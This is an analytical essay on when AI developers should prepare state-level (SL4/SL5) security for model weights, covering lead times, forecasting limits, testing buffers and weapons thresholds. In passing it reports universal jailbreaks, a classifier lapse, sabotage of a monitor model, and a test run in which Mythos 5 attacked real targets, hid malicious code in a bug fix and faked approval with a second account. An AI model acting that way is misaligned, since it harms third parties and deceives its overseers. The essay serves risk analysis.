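Thiergart and colleagues base their security target on the models they expect. They intend SL5 mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Counting from March 2026, developers have two to four years to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If new chip designs and buildings take most of that time, a developer that waits until the need is obvious will be too late. The standard says that these security capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent".

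The estimate deserves some caution. The draft gives no timetable for individual requirements, and it comes from the leaders of an organisation whose purpose is to get this work started. But others had reached similar views. RAND wrote in 2024 that some SL5 measures might take years and that some necessary equipment did not yet exist. Harris and Harris report that many critical data-centre components are on back-order for several years, and that moving their manufacture out of China would also take years. These are all expert judgements, since nobody has built an SL5 data centre.

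Lead times can also shrink. Harris and Harris expect that special government powers could considerably reduce the wait for key components, and AI tools are likely to help find and fix software flaws. Neither shortens a chip's design cycle much. In July 2026 experts were still discussing what to require. The agenda of a workshop held that month by NIST (2026) included presentations of the SL5 standard, a separate RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data-centre security.

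The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask them to operate at that level now. Companies would finish the slow work in advance and impose the most disruptive restrictions only after deciding to switch. Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an earlier description of the project, set a target of three to six months and warned that, on the default path, automated AI research would probably arrive before SL5.

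Even if SL5 takes only six months to activate, deciding late leaves the weights exposed. In the worked example, the lower level of security leaves a 20% chance of theft a year. A developer that decides to activate SL5 on the day training ends would face about an 11% chance of losing the weights before it is ready. If the last two months of training also produced copies worth stealing, the chance would rise to about 14%. To avoid this, the developer has to activate SL5 before the model is finished, based on a forecast.

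### Nevo's national sprint

Companies may not prepare even if they accept that protection has to be in place before training, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and compete with others that may spend less on security. Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 study, therefore proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the American government lead a two-to-three-year programme. The White House would coordinate the programme across defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies.

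Nevo argues that if national security came to depend on protecting AI systems tomorrow, the country would still be years from being able to do it. Starting now would let security develop alongside dangerous capabilities. Like the task force, Nevo wants the government to create the option of SL5 by developing the tools for it without necessarily deploying all of them. Having the tools would not in itself slow AI development, which answers the complaint that early preparation gives up speed for a threat that may never materialise. Developing them still costs money and takes up the time of scarce experts.

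Much of the programme is research that no single company would pay for. It includes transferring the government's anti-tampering technology to chip makers, checking software by mathematical proof, and mapping where AI hardware comes from. Nevo also suggests a strategic reserve of critical components, so the country could expand secure capacity without waiting for suppliers.

The facilities would come in stages. A feasibility study would first examine what SL5 requires and whether existing sites could be converted. Small pilot sites would follow, which could run models but not carry out their main training. Full-scale centres would come last and cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, much as it does with its national laboratories.

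Nevo's plan would also use the pilot sites as emergency sites for models whose importance becomes clear only after training. Securing models before training is meant to avoid the need for this. An emergency site could protect a model from the day it arrived, but could do nothing about copies already stolen. It would also have to be big enough for whatever work the developer wanted to continue. Such a site seems well worth having as insurance against a forecasting mistake, and a small one will be ready sooner than a large one.

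Nevo's feasibility study also qualifies the claim that SL5 cannot be retrofitted. If some existing sites can be converted, perhaps because the government built them for classified work, the lead time could be much shorter than for new construction. Thiergart and colleagues rule out retrofitting only on short notice, so the two positions are compatible.

### Training first and hardening later

A developer could train its model under ordinary security, move the weights offline as soon as training ends, and finish its defences before using the weights again. Offline storage protects weights well and is quick to arrange. Under RAND's benchmark for SL5, weights stay on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use.

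Hardening security after training protects the model only after its most exposed period. It also fails if the developer overlooks a copy of the weights. Thiergart said in 2025 that companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, and RAND warns that one less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system. The model is also unusable during the hardening, and if that takes as long as the developer's lead over competitors, the lead will be gone. Whether or not a company should accept such a pause, it will certainly be under pressure to cut it short.

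A better version is to disconnect the machines before training and add the other protections later. This needs no new chips or shielded walls, and it would block most theft over the internet. It would not stop theft through recruited employees, tampered hardware or leaked signals, which a state would try next. RAND's experts disagreed about which measures matter most, so it is unclear how much of SL5's protection early isolation would provide. Early isolation is still the strongest challenge to the idea that everything must be ready before training, because it suggests that a developer could get a useful part of the protection without years of notice.

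### Preparing for the wrong threat

Early spending can also be wasted if the developer plans for the wrong threat, because the building rules in the SL5 standard depend on the threat. Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer concerned only with the theft of weights and cryptographic keys needs one subset of the intelligence agencies' rules, while one that also fears sabotage, escape by the AI itself or the theft of research methods needs another. The developer has to choose before construction, when it knows least about the threats it will face.

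Aschenbrenner thinks that research methods need protection years before weights do, because companies are already discovering the methods behind future models. A cap on outgoing data does little to protect a method, because it may fit in a few lines of code, or someone may simply remember it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that sabotage deserves more concern than theft because it would be so much easier, even though attackers will probably be less interested in it. Developers can restrict what leaves an isolated network, but experiments need large amounts of outside data, and an attacker could hide something harmful in it. This might, for instance, corrupt the model that a company uses to monitor its other models.

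Physical sabotage may be easier still. A former special forces operator told Harris and Harris that someone could destroy a key component of a large data centre for under $20,000, and the site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent such an attack.

SL5 may also fit badly with how companies make money. It covers a network with no public services, but a commercial model must run on machines that customers can reach. RAND says more research is needed to support such models at SL5. If a company trains a model at SL5 and then releases it on weaker servers, an attacker can wait for the release. The expensive preparation makes most sense for models a company intends to keep internal, at least for a time, which is the case the standard is mainly designed for.

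Many security measures protect against more than one threat. Vetting and the two-person rule make it harder for an employee to steal weights, damage a model or copy research. Signed code and inspected hardware help against both theft and sabotage. A developer unsure about future threats can begin with these measures and pay for more specialised ones in advance only where adding them later would be very expensive. For example, extra shielding may be worth buying during construction as a precaution, whereas the developer can change rules about who may attend which meeting at any time.

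### What can wait

RAND generally advises organisations to get the measures of one level working well before they spend on the next. But if an organisation needs to climb several levels within a few years, RAND advises it to identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel. Sorted by how long they take, the measures divide roughly as follows.

| Measure | Can a developer leave it until the need is clear? | Why |
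|---|---|---|
| Site, walls and shielding | No | They form part of the building, and changes would disrupt machines in use |
| Security features in AI chips | No | Manufacturers fix them before production |
| Trusted suppliers for critical parts | No | New factories and replacement components take years |
| Vetting for the most sensitive jobs | No | Companies need enough cleared staff, and perhaps new legal powers |
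| Caps on data leaving the enclave | In part | The company can set the rate late, but must design its network and research around a cap |
| Approval by two people and signed code | In part | The tools exist, but staff need practice |
| Offline storage of a finished model | Yes | It needs little equipment, though it protects only from that day on |
| Software updates, strong login checks and fewer people with access | Yes | A company can introduce them quickly, and lower security levels already call for them |

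A developer could start the quick measures late and still reach SL5, but it has little reason to delay most of them, because they are cheap and useful against ordinary criminals.

A developer can start even the slow measures without fully committing to them. It can tell a chip maker what it needs, or choose a site with room for shielded halls, long before it commits to construction. Harris and Harris recommend building prototypes as small as a single chip or a group of eight, and having experts attack them before anyone scales up the design. They expect some or all of these prototypes to fall short of full security. How much more to commit depends on when the dangerous model will arrive, which nobody knows.

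## Setting requirements before a training run's result is known

Before a training run begins, a developer knows how much computing power it will use, what data it will train on and roughly how long the run will take, but not what the finished model will be able to do. The strongest security takes years to build, so the developer has to choose a level of protection before anyone has planned the model's training.

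### What a training plan reveals

Pretraining loss is the one result that developers can forecast well from the plan. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as computing power and data increase, so researchers can fit the curve to small, cheap models and extend it to a large one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

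Particular skills are much harder to forecast. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that developers mostly train a very good predictor and then harness the resulting intelligence, rather than building abilities one by one. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns, say, growing a virus. A model could get far better at that skill with hardly any change in its loss.

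Dangerous tasks also tend to have many steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. Its reliability on each step has risen gradually, but a tester who looks only at completed attacks sees almost no successes and then a sudden jump.

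Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model gains afterward from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on advanced AI largely assume that models become more capable through more pretraining, at a time when companies were turning to other methods.

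Progress from these other methods is uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

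Researchers have tried to forecast skills directly. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six methods on past data. Some predicted a benchmark score from computing power or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and used that to predict the score. Such methods can be useful for a skill that already has a benchmark and past scores. They are less useful for an ability that no model has yet shown, but a security requirement may depend on such an ability.

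### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had hacking skills that its training plan did not aim for. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks 1% of the time, while Mythos Preview did so 72% of the time. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Mythos Preview also found thousands of bugs in operating systems, browsers and other common software, 99% of which were still unpatched at the time. Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes its skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

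A developer might have guessed the direction of this change, since a model that writes better code is also likely to be better at finding mistakes in code. Security depends on the change's size and timing, which were much harder to guess. In the twenty-step illustration, raising the reliability of each step from about 79% to 98% raises the overall success rate from 1% to 72%, but someone watching only the individual steps might see ordinary progress.

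The jump also made experience with older models less useful. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview differed more from Opus 4.6 than earlier models had from their predecessors. Anthropic therefore gave less weight to the good record of those models when it judged whether the new one might have dangerous goals, and it concluded that it would have to speed up its work on reducing risk. It released the model only to selected organisations, which kept the hacking skills from ordinary customers, but the weights already existed and could be stolen before anyone had measured those skills.

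### A trend that broke in 2026

Even overall performance can differ from its forecast. Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. On their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The new line reaches a loss in early 2027 that the old line would not have reached until 2033.

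The fast stretch may turn out to be short. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) passes on Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code was small.

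It is also unclear what the loss figures mean for ability. Two indexes that combine many capability tests show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. To explain the difference, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. If the indexes are right, dangerous abilities may still be arriving on roughly the old schedule.

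A one-off catch-up is nearly as hard to plan security around as a lasting acceleration, because either can make a dangerous model arrive years earlier. But people inside the company may be able to predict a catch-up when outsiders can't. If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers knew that a backlog of improvements was about to produce gains, while a regulator or security task force outside the company had only the old trend to base a forecast on.

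### Safety buffers and testing intervals

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to manage this uncertainty by testing early and often. It compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it", since it would have to act on some provisions before it could specify others. Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from better tools or further training. As a safety buffer, it would design the tests to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the dangerous ability to appear.

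Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm should go off at 100, leaving a sixfold buffer. If the developer tests after every fourfold increase, the worst case is a test at 99 units that finds nothing, followed by one at 396. The alarm goes off at the second test, when compute can grow only another 1.5-fold before the model becomes dangerous. With a buffer smaller than fourfold, the model could have gone from apparently harmless to dangerous between two tests.

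The time this allows depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year, from a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in methods. At that pace, a sixfold buffer lasts just under ten months and the 1.5-fold remainder lasts about two. If progress were twice as fast, at 81-fold a year, the buffer would last about five months and the remainder about one.

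The sixfold buffer was therefore far too small to give enough notice for constructing shielded buildings and developing new chips. Security that takes 24 months to put in place would need an 81-fold buffer at the slower pace and a buffer of more than 6,500-fold at the faster. It is hard to imagine a test that could detect a coming danger in a model so much weaker. A developer could still use a sixfold buffer to decide when to switch on defences it had already prepared, especially if switching them on took six months or less, as the SL5 Task Force intends.

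Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. It disclosed that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because its techniques did not allow it to make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought this posed minimal risk while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might eventually need quantitative predictions. Eighteen months later, Mythos Preview's Firefox results departed sharply from a smooth trend.

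The same revision lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days late, and argued that more time would prevent rushed work. Rushed testing can miss capabilities, because a test shows only what the testers manage to get out of a model. Some of the company's earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. But a longer interval also allows more growth between tests. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the slower pace in Anthropic's example and ninefold, more than the old buffer, at the faster pace.

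Anthropic's regular risk reports, beginning with *Risk Report* (2026), are due every three to six months. A model can arrive between reports. When Mythos Preview did, Anthropic wrote a separate risk update for it.

Better prompts, better tools and further training can make a model more capable after it has been tested, so no test can establish everything its weights will ever be able to do. A thief who already has the weights benefits from these advances too. The level of security therefore has to allow for some improvement in capability after the last test.

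### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

Developers can also handle uncertainty by deciding in advance what to do if tests are inconclusive. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required it to treat a model as having reached a capability threshold unless it could show that this was unlikely. Anthropic relied on this rule when it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI similarly slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

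This rule requires tests that can still distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, but it doesn't require anyone to predict the result of a training run. Such tests have become scarce. In February 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that confidently ruling out that level of capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like.

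According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models already scored near the top on most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On the evidence in the original report alone, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed because of what people learned after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A developer deciding how to protect weights before training must do so before any comparable evidence exists.

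The problem had worsened by August 2026. Anthropic's risk report that month described "Model 2", an internal model the company had no plans to release. According to Axios, which quotes the report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model already solves 97 of 100 tasks, a better one can score at most three points higher.

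Other measures of Model 2 gave conflicting results. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2, perhaps because Anthropic did not give it a broad range of general skills. The research test is not very precise either, since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being newer. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure in publicly available models.

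Anthropic's current policy no longer gives specific details in advance about which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong overall argument for safety, though it acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

### How early to start

Without reliable tests, a developer has to work from a range of possible dates. Suppose the required security takes 24 months to build, and the developer thinks a model has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold within 12 months and a 50% chance of crossing it within 30 months.

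If the developer treats the six-month difference between the 24 months and the 30 as spare time and starts work in month 6, the security will be ready in month 30, and there is a 50% chance that the model arrives first. To keep the risk of being late to 10%, the security would have to be ready by month 12, so the developer needed to start a year ago.

The table fills in the dates in between, assuming that the chance of crossing the threshold is spread evenly over the first 12 months and, separately, over months 12 to 30. The last column averages over all cases, including those where the security is ready in time.

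| Work starts | Security is ready | Chance that the model comes first | Average time without the required security |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | Month 12 | 10% | 0.6 months |
| Six months ago | Month 18 | 23% | 1.6 months |
| Today | Month 24 | 37% | 3.4 months |
| Six months from now | Month 30 | 50% | 6 months |

If work starts today, more than half of the average exposure comes from the one-in-ten chance that the model arrives in the first year. Planning around the most likely date would leave out these cases, even though they leave the weights exposed the longest.

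Uncertainty about when such a model will arrive is a poor reason to wait, because the less certain the date, the earlier the work has to begin. If the developer kept the same middle estimate of 30 months but could put the one-in-ten date at month 20 instead of month 12, it would have needed to start only four months ago.

A developer that needed to start a year ago can still shorten the remaining work. If it had already finished the slow construction and needed only six months to activate the security, it could wait until month 6 to begin and still keep the risk of being late to one in ten. The forecast should also improve as the months pass. A developer that starts now can slow down or stop if the threshold turns out to be further away, but it cannot recover time lost by waiting.

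### False alarms

A rule that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability may trigger too often. Once models have saturated the tests, the developer can no longer use them to show that a new model is safe, even if it is. The company then pays for protection it may not need, and after a few such alarms its staff may stop taking them seriously. The company may also start changing the rule. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will rewrite the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic did revise its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and said it did so to track the threat better. Mowshowitz thinks the new wording covers a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other routes to the same harm.

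Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count. People in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to call it an exception, and an advance commitment is meant to stop them from acting on those reasons. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules on good evidence, because otherwise they would never dare to adopt strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes than companies now apply, especially when they respond to a pending event.

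This argument is persuasive about keeping promises, but it doesn't settle how strict the promise should be. In the earlier worked example, the higher level of security was worth 3.15*h* a year against an attacker eighteen months behind, and cost 2*h*. That calculation assumed the model was dangerous. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it is, the higher level is worth about 0.32*h*, which is less than it costs. The chance would have to be at least 63% to justify the cost. If the harm were more than six times as great relative to the cost, a one-in-ten chance would be enough. "Cannot rule out" therefore needs a probability threshold, which should depend on how bad the harm would be and how much the protection costs.

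The objection is much weaker against cheap preparation than against expensive and disruptive measures. Anthropic's July 2026 policy suggests that it may be sensible to supplement its automated research threshold with earlier or more easily measured ones that trigger lighter versions of the same measures. Such a threshold could be based on pretraining loss, which a developer can forecast before a run. Pachocki has already proposed using loss for a related purpose. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

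Loss alone would be a poor trigger. Mowshowitz points out that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a rule based on loss would have required the same security for both. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. But a trigger for early preparation can be crude. A developer could begin the slow work when either forecast loss or a general capability index passes a chosen level, and delay the restrictions that disrupt research until it has evidence from the model itself. If the alarm proved false, the developer would have done some design work and perhaps built a shielded hall that it did not yet need.

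## Biological, chemical and cyber capabilities as reasons for state-level protection

Developers most often justify stronger protection by pointing to a model's ability to hack or to help with biological or chemical weapons. These abilities make a model dangerous, but they don't by themselves mean that it needs protection from states. An amateur might gain a great deal from a stolen model's help with making a nerve agent but could hardly steal the model, while a state that could steal it may have known how to make nerve agents for decades. SL4 is worth its cost only if someone capable of a state-level theft would gain something they could not get more easily another way.

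### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026. It calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the test reports it publishes with new models.

A model reaches CB-1, which concerns known weapons, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong case that neither the product nor a theft of the weights makes individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the weights, making this case will probably require precautions against "opportunistic theft", such as central control over outside applications and software updates. Anthropic doesn't name a RAND level here, but RAND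 also uses the word "opportunistic" for its second class of attacker, the professional hacker looking for an easy target.

CB-2 concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the AI models of 2023, the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy such a weapon. A newer model crosses the threshold if it lets the team do without this scarce expertise. For a model that does, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", adjusted to the strongest plausible attackers not restrained by a credible safety regime.

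These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other developers don't. Its own plan for a CB-2 model is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 protections to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the threat. Anthropic could therefore have a model that crosses CB-2 without being committed to SL4.

### Known weapons

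Individuals and small groups without their own experts would gain most from help with known weapons. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimates that a non-expert would need months, and dozens of questions to a model, to make a biological weapon. It gives chemical weapons lower priority because an attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

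For a small group, stealing a model is harder than using a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole range of questions. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers take part each month. On RAND's scale, a criminal syndicate's operation can cost up to $1 million. A bounty isn't a market price, but the difference suggests that a small group would try a jailbreak first.

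Some people have had unfiltered access without any jailbreak. Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that read the traffic to and from its models and block dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the biological classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the lapse involved about 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted, and that the same setting prevented any record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. In a separate incident, contractors obtained a digital key that let them use the unreleased Mythos Preview for about two weeks without taking its weights.

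Suspected misuse has also come through ordinary access to models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development.

A stolen copy of a model has advantages over a jailbreak. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse, and the developer may patch the jailbreak partway through a project that takes months. The developer can't cut off someone who has the weights, but a small group would first have to be able to steal them.

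How much a novice gains from a model is also uncertain. In one of Anthropic's trials, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. The ratio of about 2.5 was slightly below Anthropic's preset warning level of 2.8. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

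Laboratory work is a stricter test than writing a plan. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic code. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 7% of the group that had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

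This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. Only four or five people in each group finished, so even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to distinguish from chance. The AI group also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks.

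A state has less to gain from this kind of help. American intelligence agencies assess that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, whose staff don't need undergraduate-level help with known agents. This is why a CB-1 model can reasonably have weaker protection than a CB-2 model, even though both could contribute to mass deaths. A state could still pass a stolen model on to others. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the thief would have to make the model widely available without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. It is doubtful that Anthropic could shut it down, since nobody can recall weights once they have spread through private copies.

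### New weapons

A secret state programme is the likely thief of a model that could help develop new weapons. Anthropic compares the help a sufficiently capable model could give to that of a team of world-class experts who suggest hypotheses, propose designs and improve them after each round of tests. A disaster would require a well-resourced programme to attempt such a weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. Anthropic thinks each step is plausible but the whole sequence is highly unlikely. It prioritises the threat because the damage could be so large, and because it sees no defence against such weapons comparable to those available against cyberattacks.

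Stealing the weights also makes more sense for a state programme than for a novice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and after an update in August 2026, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. A government scientist with an ordinary account would therefore get the weaker model's answers and leave a record of the questions, but with the weights could use the full model in private. Anthropic also removes some dangerous material from its models' training data, but thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training, which may produce a more dangerous model than any customer has used.

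Instead of stealing the model, the state could place a researcher in an organisation that Anthropic has approved for fuller access, or hire one of the few hundred specialists whom the model is supposed to replace. A theft of the kind SL4 should stop can cost up to $10 million, which may be more than the whole budget of the weapons team Anthropic describes. Theft becomes attractive mainly if the country's intelligence service already has the tools and access, or wants the model for other reasons.

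Anthropic judges that no Claude model it has released has crossed CB-2. When it released Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2 (*System Card*, 2026). Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

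The result depends partly on the wording of the threshold. Until May 2026, a model crossed it by significantly helping attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, with new weapons. Since then, a model has had to substitute for a scarce specialist. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and therefore a weakening of the policy. He is right about the kind of help required, but the revision also lowered the damage required, from weapons far worse than COVID-19 to weapons about as bad. Even so, the finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers is much closer to the old wording than to the new.

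The benefit to a thief rises gradually with the model's ability, so a model just short of CB-2 may be nearly as useful to a weapons programme as one just past it. Yet the recommended security jumps at that threshold from precautions against opportunists to roughly SL4.

### Limited release of the Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to use its hacking capabilities to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026), the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model.

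Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos for security work or biomedical research. Much of the difference comes from classifiers, which are separate from the weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights and ran them without the classifiers would have something close to Mythos. Limiting access to Mythos therefore controls what customers can do but doesn't reduce the harm from a theft. Like any stronger safeguard on a product, it may also make theft more attractive.

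### What a state gains from a stolen hacking model

One reason to defend a model that can hack against states is that they can make the most use of it. A state already has targets, analysts who can read what it steals, and legal protection for its hackers. The main limit on its operations is the number of skilled people it has, so if a model did half the work of each operation, the same staff could carry out twice as many.

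A state also has a strong reason to want its own copy of the weights. Anyone who plans an attack through a commercial service reveals the targets and methods to the developer. Anthropic intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because it can recognise some attacks only by comparing many requests. An intelligence service could avoid this monitoring by running the weights on its own machines.

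A July 2026 test gave some idea of what a copy of a model can do without its usual safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with safeguards removed and internet access. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a software project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval. It had also picked the wrong project. An intelligence service would value this skill but might hesitate to rely on an agent that could expose an operation by attacking the wrong target.

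The main counterargument is that the leading cyber powers already have such skills and, by RAND's assessment, many zero-days. If so, a stolen model would let them attack faster and more often but would add few new kinds of attack. Less capable attackers would gain more. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) finds that AI has narrowed the gap between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. The misuse it describes involved ordinary access to weaker Claude models. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos.

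This reply is much weaker for states outside the first rank. A government with many enemies and few expert hackers might gain more from Mythos than the United States or China would. But it would find the weights harder to steal, so it might have to buy a copy or get one from an ally.

### How far ahead Mythos was

A second reply is that attackers can do much of this with models that are free to download. Nolan reports that when the security firm AISLE gave such models pieces of code containing some of the flaws Mythos had found, they detected several. But AISLE's researchers already knew where to look. Spencer Whitman of the security firm Gray Swan told Nolan that the hard part is finding the weak points in millions of lines of code and confirming that an attack on them works, which Mythos did by itself. A skilled team could make up some of the difference with better tools and careful prompts.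 This again favours states, which have such teams and so depend less on stealing Mythos.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the public evidence and finds a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A model that is better at exploiting flaws than at finding them is most useful to someone who already has a supply of flaws, as leading states do. Criminals have a poorer supply in the publicly known flaws that many users are slow to patch.

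A company on the trend would need about seven months to match a model that is seven months ahead of it, but a state whose developers were behind the trend would need longer. A security executive told Nolan that Anthropic's staff had estimated that similar abilities would be widely available in six to eighteen months. In the earlier worked example, the higher level of security was clearly not worth its cost when the catch-up time was six months, and clearly worth it when the catch-up time was eighteen.

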